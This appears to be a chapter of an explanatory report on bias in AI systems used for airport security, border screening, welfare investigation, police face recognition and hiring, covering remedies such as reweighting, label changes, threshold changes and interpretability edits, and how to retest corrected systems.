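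An evaluator should separate the event a camera detects from the conclusion staff draw from it. A reviewer can confirm from the video that a passenger went through an exit the wrong way or left a bag behind, but not that the behaviour was suspicious, because the video does not show what the person intended. *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook funded by the US aviation regulator, gives the example of a system that looks for prohibited items when airport workers are screened. A guard can check its alerts by opening the bag. The guidebook lists biased algorithms among the risks of AI and recommends human oversight and regular audits.

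A camera system can detect an event perfectly and still flag some groups more often than others. Suppose an alert goes off when someone stands in the departure hall for more than 20 minutes. If 2% of travellers who can read the signs easily wait that long, and 6% of those who cannot, the second group will set off three times as many alerts per person. Many of its members may be foreigners or first-time flyers, like the confused passengers whom SPOT officers noticed. Better video or more balanced training data would not change this difference. The airport would have to compare how often alerts reveal a real security problem in each group, and drop the rule if they hardly ever do.

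A system that learns what is "normal" from past video flags whatever is rare, so it may flag people who pray in the terminal or use a wheelchair simply because few passengers do.

### Risk rules for passengers

Authorities can also select travellers before they reach the airport, using their bookings or applications. In the United States, Quiet Skies was meant to use behaviour and travel patterns to find risky travellers who were not on a watch list, so that air marshals could observe them, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2025), which was investigating the programme's alleged political abuse. The Department of Homeland Security ended Quiet Skies in June 2025, saying that officials had used it against political opponents and to benefit allies. TSA still vets passengers for security threats, according to *DHS terminates Quiet Skies watchlist program* (Bielby,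 2025). The accusations of political abuse do not show whether Quiet Skies selected people unequally by race.

Europe's travel authorisation scheme, ETIAS, is for visitors who do not need a visa, including Americans. EU lawmakers agreed to create it in 2018, and the EU planned to start it in the last quarter of 2026. Applicants fill in an online form, and the system compares their answers with databases and a set of risk indicators. These indicators combine facts such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A match sends the application to an official in one of the member states, who decides whether to refuse it.

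The ETIAS regulation forbids risk indicators based on information that reveals race, ethnic origin or religion, but it allows indicators based on nationality and city of residence. These can be proxies for ethnic origin, as a postcode can be in a loan application, so an evaluator checking for bias would have to compare how often the system sends applicants from different groups to an official.

The quality of the indicators will also depend on the statistics behind them. The regulation allows officials to use unusual rates of overstaying, refusal at the border and refused ETIAS applications. Overstaying is the better label, because the EU records entries and exits for all short-term visitors from outside the EU, whether or not an officer suspects them. Refusals partly reflect whom officials chose to examine, so using them could create a feedback loop like the one with the police patrols.

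The EU also requires airlines to give police their booking records, which police check against databases and preset criteria. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these criteria may not come from a machine-learning system that can change them without human intervention. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the automated checks identified were wrong matches. Officials found these errors by reviewing each match individually, which protected many of these people from further action. The court's figure is not broken down by ethnicity.

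### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover border control, so a border authority may still use an emotion detector if other laws allow it. The Act also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits.

The Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, along with lie detectors and systems that assess the risk posed by people entering the EU. Suppliers of such systems must use suitable training data, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. AI components of the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, have until the end of 2030 to comply if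 they are in use before August 2027.

The definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or way of walking, so it covers a system like iBorderCtrl. It does not cover a camera that only reports that someone is running, but it probably covers one that infers hostile intent from the person's movements. An airport could avoid the stricter rules by describing its product as a movement detector, even if staff treat every alert as a sign of bad intent.

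The high-risk rules should help expose problems such as iBorderCtrl's small and unbalanced group of actors. They are less certain to stop a system whose basic theory is wrong, because a supplier can report high accuracy on a label that means little. European human rights law also applies. The Dutch ruling relied on the general ban on discrimination and needed no special rules for AI.

### What better training data could repair

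SPOT had no training data, so its failures must have had other causes. TSA adopted signs of deception without good evidence that they worked, and some officers apparently selected people by appearance. The Dutch profile was a policy that explicitly allowed ethnicity to influence a stop. It would cause a training-data fault only if someone trained a model on records of those stops. In that case, random checks could provide better data, but the State would also have to stop using the old profile.

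iBorderCtrl had both kinds of fault. Its 32 actors were too few and too unrepresentative, which more participants could have corrected. Its developers also assumed that lying produces similar small movements in everyone's face, and that acted lies resemble real ones. If those assumptions are wrong, 32,000 actors in perfectly equal groups would only produce a more consistent detector of acting. Racially biased labels in emotion recognition are a plausible training-data fault, but the step from an expression to an intention depends on theory.

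An airport could test that theory before spending money on balancing the data. It could recruit volunteers from every group and give half of them a harmless forbidden object to carry through security, with a reward for avoiding selection, while the other half carried nothing. Neither the system's operators nor the staff who search people would know who was carrying an object. If the system selected no more carriers than a random draw of the same size, the airport would have no reason to use it.

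## Correcting a biased system and testing it again

Correcting a biased system requires changing whatever caused the disparity. Raising the threshold in the Dutch benefits model, for example, would not have corrected its labels. The table lists the usual remedies and the faults they address.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete race, sex or names | The rule uses the trait directly | Outcomes still differ, because proxies remain |
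| Add or reweight examples | One group has too few examples, or past decisions distort its record | The gap closes on old records but returns on new cases |
| Replace the label | The recorded result differs from what the owner wants to know | Scores fit the new label but not an independent measure |
| Move the threshold | One kind of error is too common at the current setting | The other kind rises, or staff move the threshold back |
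| Retrain or instruct a language model | The model reacts to signs of race or sex | The bias returns in realistic or indirect tests |
| Withdraw the system | It serves no valid purpose, or the harm survives repair | The process that replaces it produces the same gap |

### Deleting race when the postcode remains

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from each of two ethnic groups. Staff approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B, without considering where applicants lived.

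| | North of the city | South of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 applicants, 320 approved | 100 applicants, 80 approved |
| Group B | 100 applicants, 40 approved | 400 applicants, 160 approved |
| Share approved | 72% | 48% |

An engineer deletes ethnicity and trains a model on the postcode alone. The model gives everyone in the north a score of 72 and everyone in the south 48. If the bank lends to people who score above 60, it accepts everyone in the north and no one in the south, which is 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups was 40 percentage points when staff decided, and it is now 60.

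Deleting names from CVs can fail in the same way. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that language models could infer race from details such as the college an applicant attended. Deletion is more promising when the bias comes mainly from an explicit statement of the trait, which an employer can leave out. In the recruitment tests by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, explicit statements of the candidate's race or sex were the main cause of the differences.

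The evaluator still needs a file listing each person's group to calculate the 80% and 20% above, but the model never receives that file.

### Adding and reweighting examples

Training on racially balanced photographs narrowed the racial gap in face recognition accuracy but did not close it. The Federation of American Scientists expects similar results from such efforts in the near term, partly because developers collect too many images to know who is in them. Someone must also define the groups to be balanced. Black people in the United States may differ in appearance from Black people in East Africa, and nobody knows whether accuracy differs between Vietnamese and Korean faces. Balancing a collection by broad category can therefore leave an accuracy gap within a category.

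Reweighting leaves the examples alone and changes how much each one counts in training. A common method gives each record the weight

weight = share of records expected if approval did not depend on group ÷ share observed.

At the bank, approved members of group B are 20% of the records. Half of all applicants belong to group B and 60% of all applicants were approved, so the expected share of approved group B members is 30% and their weight is 1.5. Refused members of group A get a weight of 2, approved members of group A 0.75, and refused members of group B 0.67. After weighting, the approval rate is 60% for both groups and in both halves of the city, so the model can no longer learn the difference from the postcode.

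That result is right if prejudice caused the whole gap. If differences in income caused part of it, the weights remove that part too, and the bank will find this out only once it sees which borrowers repay.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025) describes the project. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with problems, and treat groups equally.

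The developers took more care than the Dutch tax authority had. Their model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations.

Even so, in tests the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap between the two groups closed.

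In 2023 the city tried the corrected Smart Check model on new applications, and it was biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city's caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

It is unclear why the bias reversed. New applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, whom officials had mostly chosen on suspicion. The reversal may also have been partly due to chance. If a test includes 100 innocent people from each group and the model wrongly flags about 30% of both, the measured difference has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. A developer who adjusts the weights until such a difference reaches zero may be correcting for random variation.

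Another round of reweighting might have closed the new gap, but it would not have made the model better at selecting whom to investigate. A city can hardly justify investigating more people for no gain, even if it spreads the investigations evenly. The live trial put some applicants through unnecessary investigations, but tests on old records alone would have led the city to adopt the model.

### Changing the label or the threshold

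Replacing health costs with a label that included illness removed most of the bias in the US hospital program. But a new label can have the same fault. If a hospital trains a model on the number of diagnoses, patients who seldom see a doctor will still appear healthier than they are. Testing for this fault requires a measure that does not depend on visits, such as blood tests offered to a random sample of patients.

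Changing the threshold is quicker, but it can be reversed just as quickly. UK police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of the Police National Database, then lowered it a month later because forces were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to say which threshold police now use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the laboratory's published error rates applies.

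The trade-off becomes easier if a better algorithm separates true pairs from false ones more accurately. The Home Office has bought one from Idemia.

### The Idemia test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test of the Idemia algorithm on the same 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs used to find the bias in the old algorithm. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981, and the highest score in any search for someone who was not in the database was 3,051. Any threshold between the two, such as 3,500, produced no errors for any group.

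The laboratory also tried settings outside this range, where errors appear.

| Group | Searches that wrongly returned someone, threshold 2,010 | True matches found, threshold 7,727 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 5.9% | 96.7% |
| Asian men | 6.7% | 98.3% |
| Black women | 9.1% | 90.2% |
| Black men | 3.6% | 95.3% |
| White women | 3.2% | 94.3% |
| White men | 3.8% | 96.0% |

Chance could explain the differences in the first column, which fall just short of statistical significance, but not those in the second. Black women had the worst result in both columns. This suggests that the algorithm still has more trouble telling Black women apart, and that this weakness does not show at a threshold of 3,500 because the photographs were easy.

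The new algorithm is still a large improvement. At a threshold where 2% of searches for absent people wrongly returned someone, the rate was 2.4% for Black volunteers and 1.5% for white volunteers. The old algorithm's rates at a threshold of 0.8 were 5.5% and 0.04%.

Police will use the algorithm in harder conditions than the test, because the Police National Database holds roughly 105 times as many photographs as the test database. In the test, false positives fell about tenfold for every 480 points added to the threshold. If that trend continues above the highest false score observed, then with the test database and a threshold of 3,500, about 0.004% of searches for people not in the database would wrongly return someone. With 105 times as many faces, and assuming independent comparisons, the rate would be about 0.4%, or one search in 250. Errors would still be rare, but they could again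 affect some groups more than others.

Blurred or badly lit pictures could also push true matches below the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold for each kind of use. The test included only 60 Black women. Even if 5% of Black women had a lookalike in the database close enough to cause a false match, a sample of 60 would include no such woman about one time in 20. The laboratory also left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored as highly against each other as two photographs of the same person normally do.

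The Idemia algorithm was not yet in general use in November 2026. In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational tests early in the new year. In March the minister still expected them "in the coming months" and said that an evaluation would then inform decisions about the rollout (Jones, 2026, *Police*, written answer to parliament). On 4 November the Home Office announced that forces could start introducing a new algorithm "from next year". It did not name the algorithm, but the description fits Idemia's. The police inspectors' complaint about bias, published a week later, therefore concerned a system that forces were still using two years after police chiefs learned of the fault.

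The same announcement calls the new algorithm "without bias", but the laboratory found no difference between groups only at some settings, and police will choose the setting. According to Jones, a chief constable sets the current threshold for all forces, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it. For the new service, the Home Office promises to base its recommended settings on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and to monitor fairness in use, but police can still change the settings as a matter of operational policy. Nothing would prevent a second reversal if forces again complain about a shortage of leads.

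### Instructions for a language model

An employer who rents a language model cannot change its training data or, usually, its internal workings. The easiest remedy left is to change the instructions. Gerszberg and colleagues tested two such changes on seven older models, separately and together. One asked the model to give reasons for its answer. The other added a sentence telling it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging all candidates fairly.

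Neither instruction reliably reduced the differences between the sexes. The instructions worked best for salaries, where the original bias mostly favoured men, but they did not remove it. With one of them, a version of LLaMA 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking for reasons also made the models stricter with everyone, cutting hiring by 15% when names indicated sex and by 26% when pronouns did. When the fairness sentence was already included, the cuts were 40% and 34%.

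The study's measure of bias makes it hard to judge how much an instruction helped. The measure is 1 minus the p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if sex had no effect. Suppose a model makes 3,000 decisions about each sex, hiring 50% of women and 40% of men, and an instruction raises the men's rate to 45%. The gap halves, but the bias score stays above 0.999. An employer would learn more from the gap in percentage points before and after the change.

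Earlier work had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias in a bare hiring test. Karvonen and Marks tested newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the instruction no longer prevented gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning.

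The researchers then edited the models' internal vectors, which represent a text as the model reads it. They took the difference between the average vectors for texts associated with different races to find a direction that carries information about race, and found a direction for sex in the same way. Whenever the model ran, they moved its vectors to a neutral midpoint along each direction and left everything else unchanged.

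In an invented example, a model represents each CV as two numbers, and only the first varies with race. The first number averages 3 for White-coded names and 1 for Black-coded names, so the midpoint is 2. Replacing it with the midpoint turns two copies of a CV, (3, 5) and (1, 5), into (2, 5). The model can no longer tell the copies apart, but it still has the 5, which might represent experience.

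The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them, with little loss of general ability. It worked in realistic settings even though the directions came from simple artificial examples, so it is considerably better supported than any instruction. But only people with access to a model's internal numbers can use it, which in practice means the developer or an employer running a model whose weights are public. An employer using GPT-4o through a web service would have to ask OpenAI to do it.

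A developer can also train the system further, but this may only hide a bias, so the retest has to include indirect signs of race, such as a person's dialect or college.

### Whether algorithms are easier to correct than people

If repairs to a system have only partly worked, an authority might prefer to return the decision to its staff. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that this could make discrimination harder to find. A manager who rejects an applicant can give a respectable reason afterwards, and may sincerely believe it. Nobody can rerun the manager's decision with only the applicant's race changed. The designers of an algorithm, by contrast, have to choose a label, features and training data. An investigator can examine each choice and rerun the program with altered inputs.

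Mullainathan had studied bias in both people and software. The CV experiment in Boston and Chicago did not show how to change any particular recruiter's mind, but the study of the hospital program led directly to a new label.

Human decisions also leave much room for improvement in some fields. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and four colleagues simulated bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants than judges did, with no increase in failures to appear in court, while also reducing racial disparities. This is an estimate of what a well-run program could do, since nobody observed how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

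Kleinberg and his colleagues say their argument holds only if the law makes organisations keep records and let investigators see them. Several of the cases do not meet this condition. The Dutch government can no longer reconstruct whom its benefits model selected, the leading AI companies keep their training data secret, and British police will not disclose their threshold. An algorithm loses most of its advantage over a manager when nobody outside can examine it, and its errors affect far more people.

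Someone also has to want the correction. An engineer can change a threshold in minutes, but the police chiefs' reversal was a decision about which errors to accept. The argument correctly describes what is technically possible, and it is a good reason to demand access to a particular system, but not a good reason to trust that system before anyone has had access.

### When repair is the wrong response

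In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argue that work on bias draws attention away from the decision whether to build a system at all. A face recognition program that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for mass surveillance. Once a system has been certified as fair, opponents may find it harder to argue that it should not exist.

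Amsterdam's welfare recipients raised this objection while the city was still improving Smart Check. The Participation Council, which advises the city on their behalf, opposed using the model. It was concerned about treating applicants as suspects, and making the model less biased did not address that concern. The Home Office used the phrase "without bias" to promote wider police use of face recognition, an example of what Powles and Nissenbaum feared.

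The objection is most persuasive where equal accuracy would leave the main harm in place. A camera network can intimidate people at a demonstration even if it never makes a mistake. The objection is weaker where somebody has to make the decision anyway. A hospital with too few places for extra care must choose between patients, and refusing to repair its program would have left sicker Black patients without help. An authority should therefore establish that it needs a system and that the system works before it spends money on equalising the errors.

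Regulators can also force a withdrawal. The Federation of American Scientists reports that US federal regulators banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. They cited inadequate safeguards before the launch and higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. In one incident, staff had searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. A milder step is to pause a system, as Essex Police voluntarily did with its live cameras before an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

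When an authority switches off a biased system, people still make the decisions in some other way, which may be as unequal as the Dutch rule about large benefit payments. Rite Aid's guards, for example, can still follow customers around the shop without facial recognition. The authority should therefore measure the outcomes of whatever replaces the system, by group and on the same scale as before.

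### The retest

A correction changes the system, so earlier test results no longer apply. Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose that, before launching a hiring model, the employer screen the wording of its advertisements, submit matched candidates from different groups, and apply the four-fifths rule to the results. In general, retesting a system takes four steps.

1. Collect fresh cases after the correction is final. Reusing the old test, as the laboratory did with its 401 volunteers, allows a direct comparison with the previous system, but new people are necessary to find out whether the improvement extends beyond them.

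2. Use the real operating settings. These include the threshold, the size of the database, the quality of the images, the full instructions to a language model and the staff who review its output. The Idemia test left out human review, so it cannot show whether officers would catch the remaining errors.

3. Report both error rates for each combination of race and sex, with the number of people behind each figure. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 3% one at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 760 people in each group, or over 4,500 for six groups.

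4. Keep checking after launch, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the software, the threshold or the database. Staff should examine a random sample of the people whom the system did not flag, and record each time they overrule it. The owner should decide in advance how large a disparity will lead it to suspend the system.

British police do not yet do the last of these consistently. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the ICO was still calling on forces that use face recognition to follow its recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny, Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that police were failing to log their searches. Without a log, neither the force nor anyone who later tests the replacement can find the people who became suspects because of a false match.
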